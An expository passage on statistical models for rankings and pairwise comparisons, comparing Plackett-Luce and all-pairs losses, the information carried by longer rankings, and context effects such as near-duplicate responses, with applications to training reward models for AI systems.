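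Equal weights are inefficient because they give the early stages too much influence. In a ranking of nine, the first-place option wins eight pairs but the eighth-place option wins only one. Khetan and Oh weight each pair by one over the number of options ranked below its winner, so the weights at each stage add up to one. In simulations with 1,024 options, where each person ranked their top m from a set of 128, this weighting was as accurate as the full likelihood and more accurate than equal weighting.

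Weights matter much more when choice sets differ in size. In another of their simulations, 1,024 people ranked their top eight out of 128 options, and 81,920 people chose the better of two. The rankings supplied about a million pairs, which far outnumbered the choices between two options. With equal weights, the mean squared error was roughly ten times as large as with the proposed weights.

OpenAI avoided this problem by averaging the InstructGPT loss over the pairs in each ranking, but this gave longer rankings too little weight. A ranking of nine got the same total weight as a ranking of four, while Khetan and Oh's weights would add up to 8 for the first and 3 for the second.

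One of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's results seems to favour splitting. Besides the asymptotic variances, they derive upper limits on the error that hold for finite samples. Leaving out an adjustable penalty term, the limits are proportional to

Whole rankings: √[K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

All pairs: √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

where d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the limit fails, and γ is a number that shrinks as the possible range of rewards grows. Since K⁴ is inside the square root, it multiplies the limit by K², or 81 for rankings of nine.

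But the actual error can be smaller than its upper limit. The paper suggests that its proof for whole rankings is probably too loose, and we can partly confirm this from the formulas. As the range of rewards grows, γ shrinks much faster for whole rankings than for pairs, even when K = 2. The two losses are identical when K = 2, so the difference must come from the proofs.

Whole rankings also did better in their simulations. They drew the true weights and three features for each response from normal distributions, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and estimated the weights with both losses. The error of both estimates fell as the number of rankings grew. The Plackett-Luce estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

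### When the model is wrong

The all-pairs loss needs a weaker assumption about the data than the Plackett-Luce loss. It gives the right worths whenever the chance that one option finishes ahead of another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, even if the full rankings don't follow the Plackett-Luce model.

Ranking from the bottom up with inverse worths is one such case, since it leaves every pairwise probability in the running example unchanged. With rankings of this kind, the all-pairs estimates still approach 5, 3 and 2, but the Plackett-Luce estimates approach about 4.9, 3.0 and 2.1. More data removes the extra variance from splitting but not this small bias.

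The difference can be larger. Suppose half of all judges answer A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Each option finishes ahead of each other option half the time, so the all-pairs loss gives all three the same worth. The Plackett-Luce loss gives B a worth of 0.414 and the others 0.293 each, so B should beat A 59% of the time. B gains because it never comes last, and an option in last place has lost at both stages. Splitting is clearly better here for predicting pairwise choices, but neither fit is right about first place, since B never ranks first and its predicted chance of doing so is 33% with the all-pairs loss and 41% with the Plackett-Luce loss.

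A dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi shows a milder disagreement. Azari Soufiani and colleagues treated Hunter's maximum-likelihood estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the truth and tried to recover it from smaller samples. Hunter's method got closer to it than their all-pairs method did, although the two had performed equally well on simulated data. They attribute this to the Plackett-Luce model fitting the sushi rankings poorly. The test also favoured Hunter's method, because that method had produced the estimate they treated as the truth.

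Khetan and Oh instead measured how well the estimated order agreed with people's actual rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.309 for both maximum likelihood and their weighted pairs, and 0.315 when they sorted the sushi by average rank. The choice of loss made almost no difference to finding a single order that suits most people.

Whole rankings may also be more robust. Xu and Kankanhalli studied almost certain preferences, where a small change in one pairwise probability can greatly change the others that the model implies. They proved that the Plackett-Luce model for longer rankings is less sensitive to such changes than the Bradley-Terry model.

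### Computing costs

Computing time is not much of a reason to split a full ranking. Adding up the worths from the bottom of the ranking gives the denominator for every stage in one running total, so the work grows only in proportion to the ranking's length. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found rank-breaking much faster than the MM algorithm, but they assumed that the work in each MM pass grows with the cube of the number of options. When a neural network computes the scores, most of the time goes into scoring the responses, and the full-ranking and pairwise losses both need each response scored only once.

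Computing standard errors is a more serious difficulty. Han and Xu's formula for the variance of the Plackett-Luce estimate adds up terms for all possible orders of the options. With eight options, this takes 720 times as much work as their formula for all pairs. Because the sum takes so much work, they did not use the full likelihood for their horse-racing data, where a race could have 14 runners. An analyst can usually avoid the sum by computing standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood of the observed rankings.

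### A comparison in robot training

These results assume simple scores or simulated judges. In August 2026, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs tested both losses on neural-network reward models for a simulated robot arm, in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. The arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. Four times per round, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, ranked a new random selection of K stored images by how close the task was to completion. The reward model learned from these rankings, and the robot learned from the reward model.

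The researchers tried K = 3, 4 and 5. For each combination of task, K and loss, they ran the whole training process five times with different random seeds and then tested each robot in 20 attempts. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | K | Plackett-Luce loss | All-pairs loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
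| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The all-pairs loss did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54% overall, against 52% for the Plackett-Luce loss. Only the last comparison, where the Plackett-Luce loss scored 26% against 7%, had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. It was 0.045, and correcting for the nine comparisons raised it to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that this result is evidence for keeping rankings whole, though they advise caution. The result seems too weak to support even that, especially since the all-pairs loss was slightly ahead on the same task with four images.

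The experiment also doesn't show that the losses are equally good. Results varied enormously between seeds. With five images and the all-pairs loss, the five robots closed the door in 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0% of attempts. Given the spread in that comparison, the average success rates would have had to differ by about 85 percentage points to reach the threshold. A robot's success also depends on what it happens to try during training, so it measures the reward model's quality only indirectly. And GPT-5.6 Luna had to give a complete ranking even when the images barely differed, so some of the order was probably guesswork. Katkuri and colleagues note that Lee, Yi and Oh also got better practical results from a pair-based version of their own learning algorithm.

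The choice of images had a much clearer effect than the choice of loss. In a smaller test on the drawer task, the researchers used the Plackett-Luce loss with only one ranking of three images per round. When they picked images from different stages of the task instead of at random, average success over three seeds rose from 27% to 93%.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show in theory why it matters which responses the data cover. In their example with four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward yields, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best response, however many comparisons there are. Keeping rankings whole doesn't remove this problem. Lowering the estimated reward of responses that the comparisons cover poorly makes the shortfall shrink towards zero as the data grow.

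## How much more does a longer ranking teach?

Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of four evenly matched options gives about as much information as 3.8 separate paired comparisons, although it orders six pairs. A ranking of ten gives about as much as 14 comparisons, although it orders 45 pairs. Choosing only the winner gives less information than two comparisons, however many options there are.

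### Information in one ranking

These figures come from Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate an unknown number. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value. With many independent answers, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 1 divided by their total information, so a question with twice the information needs half as many answers to reach the same variance.

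For a winner choice, the curvature in option i's score is p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the chance that i wins. If m options have equal worths, each wins with probability 1/m, and adding up over the options gives

information in a winner choice = m × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m) = 1 − 1/m

A pair therefore carries 0.5, and choosing the winner from four items carries 0.75. A winner choice always carries less than 1, however many items there are, so it is worth less than two pairs.

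In a full ranking, the information from all K − 1 stages adds up:

information in a full ranking = (1 − 1/K) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K

where H_K is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, as before. For four options this is 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5, or 1.92, which is 3.8 times the information in a pair.

| Options | Winner only | Full ranking | Equivalent separate pairs | Pairs implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
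| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 12.3 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 45 |

The number of implied pairs grows with the square of K, but the information grows only in proportion to K. In terms of noisy utilities, a ranking of four options uses four impressions, one per option, and each impression appears in three of the six implied pairs, whereas six separate comparisons use twelve new impressions.

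Unequal worths lower the figures, because a more predictable answer gives less information. In the running example, with worths 5, 3 and 2, the winner alone gives 0.62 and the full ranking gives 1.08.

In the contest between twelve optimisation algorithms in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, the eight rankings took 96 runs and the 528 separate comparisons took 1,056. If the algorithms are evenly matched, the rankings carry only 71 units of information, against 264 for the comparisons. It would take about 30 rankings, or 360 runs, to provide as much information as the comparisons. Ranking would then save about two-thirds of the runs, rather than the ten-elevenths that the count of pairs suggests.

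### Finding a near-best option

The same arithmetic explains a result that surprised Saha and Gopalan in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*. They study a learner trying to find a good option among n. In each round the learner picks k options and sees either the winner or a top-m ranking, drawn from the Plackett-Luce model. The learner decides when to stop and must then name an option that would beat the best one with probability above 1/2 − ε. The chance of failure must be at most δ.

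In the worst case, the number of rounds the learner needs is at least of order

Winner only: (n/ε²) × log(1/δ)

Top-m ranking: (n/(mε²)) × log(1/δ)

Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that achieve these rates up to a logarithmic factor. Neither rate depends on the set size k, so seeing the winner of ten options is no better than seeing the winner of two, apart from constant factors. A top-m ranking, however, cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about m.

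The hard case behind these bounds has one option slightly stronger than the rest, which are all equal. The learner has to rule out every other option as the best, and that takes information of order 1/ε² about each. If the learner picks sets at random, a given option appears in a fraction k/n of the rounds. Each time it appears, the winner carries information of about (1/k)(1 − 1/k) about its score. Multiplying the two gives

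(k/n) × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k) = (1 − 1/k)/n

Larger sets test each option more often, but each test gives less information because the option rarely wins. Going from pairs to sets of ten raises the information per round from 0.5/n to 0.9/n, which is less than double. A top-m ranking adds further stages, each giving nearly as much information as the first while many options remain. Ranking the top three of ten gives 2.66/n, about three times as much as observing only the winner.

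Saha and Gopalan offer a different heuristic based on counting bits. Naming one winner out of k takes about log k bits and listing the top m takes about m log k, so the second answer is m times as informative. This gives the right factor for m but is less convincing for k, since log k does grow with the size of the set. Bits measure how unpredictable an answer is, and much of that unpredictability is noise that carries no information about the worths.

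A learner may also be penalized for offering poor options while it learns. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, give the example of a drinks company that sells a selection of new drinks while expert tasters rank them. The company's regret is the gap between the worth of the best drink and the average worth of the drinks on sale, summed over all rounds. After T rounds, the lowest achievable regret is of order (n/m) log T, and again the maximum set size makes no difference. Their algorithm never offers more than m + 1 drinks at once, because ranking the top m of m + 1 drinks gives a full ranking.

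All this describes the worst case. When one option is far ahead, large sets can help even if the learner sees only winners. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* compares two cases in which the best option has worth 1. Its rivals have worth 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. In the second case, the best option wins a set of ten 92% of the time, and each win counts against nine rivals at once. The number of rounds needed can then fall by a factor of up to k. Such predictable results carry little Fisher information, but the learner only needs to identify the best option, not measure the others.

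### Recovering the whole order

Putting all n options in order is only slightly harder than finding a good one under the definition of success in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018). That definition allows the learner to swap two options if their worths differ by less than ε, with the best option's worth set to 1. The learner then needs on the order of (n/ε²) × log(n/δ) rounds when it sees only winners, and m times fewer when it sees top-m rankings, again regardless of set size.

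That definition allows mistakes among weak options. Suppose the worths are 1, 0.02 and 0.01. The last two differ by only 0.01, so with ε = 0.05 the learner may put them in either order, even though one beats the other two times in three. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which allows a swap only if the utilities differ by less than ε. In the Plackett-Luce model the utilities are the scores, which are the logarithms of the worths. Here they differ by 0.69, so the swap is not allowed.

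On this definition, seeing only winners is much worse. Alovisetti and colleagues assume that the judge sees every option in every round, and they allow any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, which includes normal and Gumbel noise. If V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise and P_min is the weakest option's chance of winning, the number of rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

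Full rankings: V/ε²

Winner only: V/(P_min × ε²)

P_min can't exceed 1/K, so the second figure is at least K times the first and can be far larger. In the example, the weakest option wins once in 103 rounds on average. A learner that sees only winners can compare the two weak options only by counting their rare wins, while every full ranking puts them in order.

Part of this penalty comes from the fixed choice set. A learner who could show the judge only the two weak options would not have to wait for either to beat the strong one. Alovisetti and colleagues leave that case and top-m rankings open.

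### Choosing which responses to rank

For a long time, no theoretical result for reward models showed any benefit from longer rankings. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) lists three earlier guarantees, including the one by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in which the upper limit on the error grows as K² or K³. These limits must be loose, since a learner could always keep one pair from each ranking, chosen in advance, and ignore the rest.

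In Lee and colleagues' setting, a random prompt arrives in each round, and the algorithm picks at least two and at most K of the available responses for a judge to rank. The reward is a weighted sum of d features. After T rounds, the algorithm chooses a response to each prompt, and its error is the average reward it loses by not choosing the best one.

Their algorithm, M-AUPO, keeps track of which combinations of features it has already learned about. It starts each set with the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain. It then adds one response at a time, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes faster, Lee and colleagues prove that

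error ≤ about (d/T) × √(1/|S₁| + 1/|S₂| + … + 1/|S_T|)

where |S_t| is the number of responses in round t. If every set has K responses, this becomes d/√(KT), which does fall as rankings get longer. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error of lower order than d/(K√T).

The two limits on the error differ by a factor of √K, which corresponds to a factor of K in the number of rounds. With nine responses, the upper limit therefore requires nine times as many rounds as the lower one. The lower limit appears to be the loose one, because a ranking has K − 1 stages and each can add only a bounded amount of Fisher information. The error should therefore shrink roughly as 1/√K rather than 1/K.

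For the Plackett-Luce loss, the term left out of the upper limit is d²K⁴/(κT), where κ is at most e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. If we ignore constants and logarithms, rankings of nine items would need more than 10¹³ × d² rounds before this term became smaller than the one kept. With the all-pairs loss, the K⁴ disappears and the figure is about 1.5 million × d². So the proof establishes a trend for enormous datasets, and evidence for a gain at realistic sizes has to come from experiments.

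In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated 100 prompts with 100 possible responses and five features. The error fell as K rose from 2 to 10. After 200 rounds with K = 5, the errors were:

| Method | Plackett-Luce loss | All-pairs loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs: current favourite and a random rival | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random sets of five | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO, up to five | 0.04 | 0.02 |

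Longer rankings and better-chosen sets helped by similar amounts. The all-pairs loss did slightly better throughout, even though it has larger variance under the Plackett-Luce model. Lee and colleagues attribute its advantage in M-AUPO to the choice of sets. The algorithm can calculate a set's uncertainty exactly with the all-pairs loss, but with the Plackett-Luce loss it has to average over possible rankings, and it can only approximate that average.

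The second experiment used 5,000 real prompts from each of two datasets, TREC-DL and NECTAR, and it used only the all-pairs loss. A language model supplied 2,048 features for each response. The error again fell as K rose, this time from 2 to 7. With K = 3, M-AUPO's error after 20,000 rounds was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on NECTAR, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for random sets.

Neither experiment used human rankings. In the second, an existing reward model served as the true reward and generated the rankings. Fatigue therefore had no effect on them, and each ranking counted as one round whether it covered two responses or seven. The experiments show that longer rankings carry more information when they are generated as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, but they don't show that longer rankings are worth the time they would take a person.

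### Independent pairs within a ranking

Another argument for longer rankings is based on disjoint pairs, which have no option in common, such as A against B and C against D. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the results of disjoint pairs in a ranking are independent under the Plackett-Luce model. They present this as a consequence of what Hunter calls internal consistency, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes as an extension of Luce's choice axiom to several options.

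The shortest proof uses the noisy utilities. Whether A finishes ahead of B depends only on the noise in the utilities of A and B, and whether C finishes ahead of D depends only on the noise in those of C and D. The four noise terms are independent, so the two results are too. The same holds for any Thurstone model with one independent noise draw per item.

We can check this with worths of 5, 3, 2 and 10 for A, B, C and D. Six of the 24 rankings put A ahead of B and C ahead of D, and their probabilities add up to 0.104. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities, 5/8 × 2/12, gives the same number.

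A ranking of K options therefore contains K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down. Wang and colleagues use this to ask people fewer questions. Their method compares each new sequence of actions with a fixed reference sequence many times to get a reliable average. One ranking of four copies of A and four copies of B could replace four separate comparisons of A with B. In theory, this reduces the number of questions by a factor of about K, up to the point where one ranking supplies all the repeats needed.

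Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work with people, and suggest that the gain may be an artefact of the model. They are surely right about copies. A person would form one impression of all four copies of an answer, as with the identical cups of coffee. The four comparisons would then agree, and we would learn no more from the ranking than from a single pair.

The assumption is more reasonable when the pairs contain different responses, but the same preference can still affect both comparisons. If A and C are long answers and B and D are short ones, a judge who likes detail will probably prefer both A and C.

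Even when the model holds, disjoint pairs use only part of the information in a ranking. In a ranking of four items, two disjoint pairs carry 1.0 of the 1.92 units of information, and this share falls towards a quarter as rankings get longer.

### What a longer ranking costs

Since K − H_K grows almost in proportion to K, a longer ranking is worthwhile if the time it takes doesn't grow much faster than its length. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, measured this time with 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers ranked New York hotels by dragging them up and down a list. Each hotel had only four attributes: its guest rating, its price, and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport.

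A full ranking of K hotels took about 5.33 × K seconds. When workers saw ten hotels and ranked only the top m, they took about 32.25 + 1.38 × m seconds. Combining these times with the information under equal worths gives:

| Question | Seconds | Information | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 10.7 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| Full ranking of 4 | 21.3 | 1.92 | 5.4 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 53.3 | 7.07 | 8.0 |
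| Best of 10 | 33.6 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Top 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 2.66 | 4.4 |

Asking for the best of ten is the worst use of the workers' time, because they read about all ten hotels and then report only their favorite. Zhao and colleagues think workers spend most of their time reading and forming preferences, after which ranking each further hotel takes little more than a second. They also simulated a system that repeatedly asks the question that offers the most information for its cost. With one common measure of information, the system almost always asked for a full ranking of ten. With the other two, it asked for a mixture of rankings and pairwise comparisons, and rarely for the best of ten.

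However, the simulated answers followed the Plackett-Luce model, and the timings don't measure how carefully people ranked. The workers earned 30 cents for nearly six minutes' work, so they had good reason to hurry. If they ordered the lower places carelessly, the table overstates the value of the longer rankings.

Judging AI responses is much slower. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose to only 455 seconds, so here too most of the effort seems to go into reading and weighing the responses.

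At that pace, a ranking of four saves time if it takes less than 3.8 × 7, or about 27 minutes. Reading four responses at the same speed would take 14 minutes, which leaves about 13 for rereading. A ranking of nine breaks even at about 86 minutes and would take 31 minutes at the same speed. But nobody in these studies timed a ranking of nine long answers, and the judge would have to remember the first while reading the last, so the estimate for nine seems much less reliable than the one for four.

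A judge can also skip the hardest part of the ranking, which is ordering the middle items. In best-worst scaling, people see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. As *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) explains, this settles five of the six pairs, all but the middle two items. Under the Plackett-Luce model with equal worths, the two picks carry 1.79 units of information, or 93% of what a full ranking of four would give. The missing pair adds so little because both middle items have already been compared with the best and the worst.

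## What happens when options are similar or affect one another?

The Plackett-Luce model gives each option a single worth that stays the same in every choice set. It therefore predicts choices poorly when near-copies compete for the same supporters, or when one option changes how people see another. Other models relax this assumption, but they need more data or computation, and some still fail on exact copies.

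### Debreu's duplicates

Suppose A and B have equal worth, so each wins half the choices between them. If B′, an exact copy of B, is added, it must have the same worth as B, so A's chance of winning under the model falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But if the people who prefer B pick between the copies at random, A should still win half the time and each copy a quarter. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's theory in 1960, with a Debussy quartet as A and the same Beethoven symphony under two conductors as B and B′. Later writers usually use a red bus and a blue bus as the copies.

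The error also affects later places in the ranking. If people have firm tastes, half of them rank A first and half rank A last, so A never comes second. With equal worths, the Plackett-Luce model puts A second a third of the time. When B is ranked first, the model gives A and B′ equal chances of coming second, even though anyone who ranks B first prefers B′ to A.

If we fit the model to these people's answers, the estimates depend on which answers we use:

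| Data used in the fit | Estimated chance that A beats B | Estimated chance that A wins from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 67% | 50% |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce loss | 44% | 28% |
| Full rankings, all-pairs loss | 50% | 33% |
| True values | 50% | 50% |

The Plackett-Luce loss makes A look weaker than B because A loses two stages whenever it comes last but wins only one when it comes first. No set of worths can give both true values, because the three worths must be equal if all three pairwise contests are even.

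### Near-identical AI responses

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) apply the objection to AI training in *RLHF and IIA*. (IIA, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is another name for Luce's choice axiom.) They asked two OpenAI models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. When each comparison contained one answer from each model and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the reward model correctly scored GPT-4's higher. But when each set contained three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, it scored GPT-3.5's higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

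For example, suppose judges choose among three detailed answers and one short one, and 70% of them prefer detailed answers but have no preference among the three. Each detailed answer then wins about 23% of the time, while the short one wins 30%. The short answer looks best unless more than three-quarters of the judges prefer detail.

Full rankings bias the estimate in the opposite direction from winner-only data, which imply that the short answer would beat a detailed one 56% of the time. The true rate is 30%. If the same judges rank all four answers, the Plackett-Luce loss gives 20%, while the all-pairs loss gives the correct 30%. This is a good reason to split rankings into pairs when a list contains several versions of the same answer.

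Pairwise comparisons only partly solve the problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of an option can substantially change the scores from the standard pairwise fit, even with unlimited data. The fit ranks options by their average win rate against all the others, so adding a copy of B makes every other option's record against B count twice.

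For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. B has the highest average win rate, 55%, against 52.5% for A. Adding a copy of B raises A's average to 55% and lowers B's to about 53%, so A now gets the highest score. This happens only because the three percentages don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they did, the copy would leave the other scores unchanged, apart from the effect of any penalty on large scores.

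Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in space and set its weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In one of their examples, three responses lie at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third response, the pair has a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

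Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator with different tastes for food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the scores under the weighted fit. However, they built this dataset to show the problem, and they leave open how often near-copies matter in practice. The method also depends on the measure of similarity, which may rate two answers as similar because they share most of their wording, even if they reach opposite conclusions.

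### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Debreu's example is an extreme case of the similarity effect, in which a new option draws choices disproportionately from the options it resembles. The psychologist Amos Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model offers one explanation. As Ragain and Ugander describe it, a person picks a feature that some options share, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Someone who starts with "by Beethoven" discards the Debussy, however many Beethoven recordings there are.

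Adding an option can also help a similar one, which is called the attraction effect. Suppose one laptop is light and another is powerful. Adding a third that is slightly heavier than the first and worse in every other respect can make the first look better and win it more buyers. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular because a new, more extreme one makes it the middle choice. For example, adding a very expensive wine to a menu can make the next most expensive one seem reasonable.

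All three effects change the odds between existing options, so they violate the choice axiom. The attraction effect can also violate a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never raises another option's chance of winning. Ragain and Ugander note that every random utility model satisfies regularity. If the random utilities of existing options don't depend on which other options are available, a new option can lower their chances of winning but can't raise them. Correlated noise can therefore explain the similarity effect, but not an attraction effect that increases an option's chance of winning.

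### Testing the axiom and the ranking postulate

Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, asked people either to compare occupations in pairs or to rank them by prestige. The results gave the choice axiom qualified support, but Luce's ranking postulate did not hold. They concluded that his theory could still measure prestige on a ratio scale if researchers who use rankings structure the task carefully.

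When people rank options, they may not make the same choices they would make if asked to choose directly. The evidence for Luce's choice axiom is weaker than it may seem, because data on pairs can't confirm it.

Seshadri and colleagues found a context effect in 2002 ballots from three Irish constituencies. They predicted each place on a ballot from the candidates still available. With a model that allows context effects, the third place was easier to predict than the fourth, even though fewer candidates remained for the fourth. They suggest this is because many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop ranking others. Once a voter has ranked one member of a party, another member becomes a more likely next choice, whereas the Plackett-Luce model keeps the odds among the remaining candidates fixed.

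Every voter might satisfy the choice axiom even though the electorate violates it, because the electorate mixes supporters of different parties. The pattern therefore doesn't show that any voter's opinion of a candidate depends on who else is available.

### Changing the choice rule

Building rankings by winner removal doesn't require the choice axiom, since the ranking probabilities add up to one under any choice rule. Ragain and Ugander also prove that, when the number of options is prime, the only other methods with this property fill the places in a different fixed order, such as last to first. The proof assumes that the method treats all options alike, and they conjecture that the result holds for any number of options.

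The pairwise choice Markov chain can be pictured as an eye darting between the remaining options, with a separate rate of movement for each ordered pair. An option's chance of being chosen is the long-run share of time the eye spends on it. After each choice, the process starts again without the chosen option. If the rate from i to j is w_j / (w_i + w_j), the model reduces to Plackett-Luce.

Other rates can represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern, but they don't solve Debreu's problem. If all three pairs are evenly matched, the eye moves equally fast in both directions between any two options. It then spends a third of its time on each, so A's chance of winning is again 1/3.

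### Contextual repeated selection

Seshadri and colleagues developed another of these rules further, in a model called contextual repeated selection. Each option shifts the scores of the others. If u_xz is the amount that the presence of z adds to x's score, then

P(x wins from S) = exp(sum of u_xz over the other options z in S) / (sum over every y in S of exp(sum of u_yz over the other options z in S))

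The probability of a ranking is the product of these chances across the stages. Once an option wins a stage, it no longer affects the others. The choice rule is a reformulation of one that Batsell and Polking proposed for market shares in 1985.

In Debreu's example, suppose B and B′ each lower the other's score by log 2, or about 0.69, and every other shift is zero. When all three options are available, A has a score of 0 and B and B′ each have −0.69, so A is chosen with probability 1/2 and each copy with probability 1/4. Without B, B′ has a score of 0, so A and B′ are equally likely to be chosen. The model now predicts every direct choice correctly.

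It still gets the rankings wrong. When B comes first, B′ should always come second, but the model predicts this only half the time. If we train the model only on rankings, it can learn that B′ almost always beats A when only those two remain. But it will then make the same prediction for a direct choice between A and B′, where the true probability is one half. The choice rule depends only on which options remain, so it can't account for what B's win revealed about the person's taste.

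The full model for n options has n(n − 1) shifts. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the ranking probabilities, so n(n − 1) − 1 are free. Three options have five free shifts, enough to fit any ranking probabilities above zero. Ten options have 89, compared with 9 free worths in the Plackett-Luce model.

The low-rank version saves numbers by giving each option two lists of length r. One list, t_x, describes how x responds to others, and the other, c_z, describes how z affects them. The shift is then

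u_xz = c_z1 × t_x1 + … + c_zr × t_xr

For n options, the rank-r version stores 2nr numbers. With 74 racing drivers, the rank-8 version stores 1,184 numbers, while the full model has 5,402 shifts. With ten options, however, the rank-8 version stores 160 numbers, more than the 90 in the full model.

Even a rank-1 model includes the Plackett-Luce model as a special case. If each option z lowers the score of every other option by its own Plackett-Luce score r_z, then each option's total is its own score minus the sum of all the scores in the set. That sum is the same for every option, so the totals differ only by the options' own scores, as in Plackett-Luce.

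### How much data it needs

For the Plackett-Luce model, Seshadri and colleagues prove that the total expected squared error in the scores is at most a constant times n/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of full rankings. No method can achieve a better rate. For the full contextual model, they bound the total error in the shifts by a constant times n⁷/ℓ. Both constants depend on how extreme the true scores or shifts can be.

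They consider the second bound too pessimistic, and in their simulations the error was closer to n²/ℓ. Since the model has about n² shifts, each shift would then need about as many rankings as a score does in the Plackett-Luce model. For the low-rank version, the error in simulations appeared to be about nr/ℓ. The theory guarantees less at realistic sizes, since n⁷ is 100,000 times n² with ten options.

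Observing choices from every set of each of two different sizes is enough to determine all the shifts, apart from some technical exceptions. With full rankings, the easiest way to meet this condition is for every option to come first at least once, which takes at least n rankings. Seshadri and colleagues prove that on the order of n(log n)² rankings are very likely to be enough if no shift is too large. Many more may be needed if one option is very unlikely to come first.

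The full model's log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The low-rank version lacks this guarantee, but gradient methods often find the best fit in practice.

### Results on real rankings

Both papers fitted the models to four-fifths of each dataset and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of a test ranking, so lower is better. CRS stands for contextual repeated selection. The last column is for the Mallows model, which scores rankings by their distance from a central order.

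| Data | Plackett-Luce | CRS, rank 1 | CRS, rank 8 | Markov chain | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.94 | 13.47 | 13.91 | 22.23 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 8.18 | 7.59 | 8.15 | 11.65 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 6.27 | 5.86 | 6.12 | 7.21 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 8.23 | 7.56 | 8.05 | 11.85 |
| NASCAR | 113.0 | 112.1 | 102.6 | 95.6 | 238.5 |
| Search results, 727 datasets | 12.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 22.5 |
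| Small datasets, full rankings only | 5.52 | 5.53 | 5.54 | 5.20 | 7.05 |
| Small datasets, full or partial rankings | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

On the sushi data, guessing at random among the 10! possible rankings would score 15.10. The rank-8 model nearly doubles the Plackett-Luce model's improvement over guessing, and on average it makes each test ranking about 2.2 times as probable. The rank-4 model achieves most of this gain. On the small datasets of full rankings, contextual repeated selection gave no gain.

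In the elections, the contextual model predicted first places about as well as the Plackett-Luce model. Its predictions improved most over that model's for the places just below the top. An analyst who wants to predict only the winner may therefore have little reason to use it.

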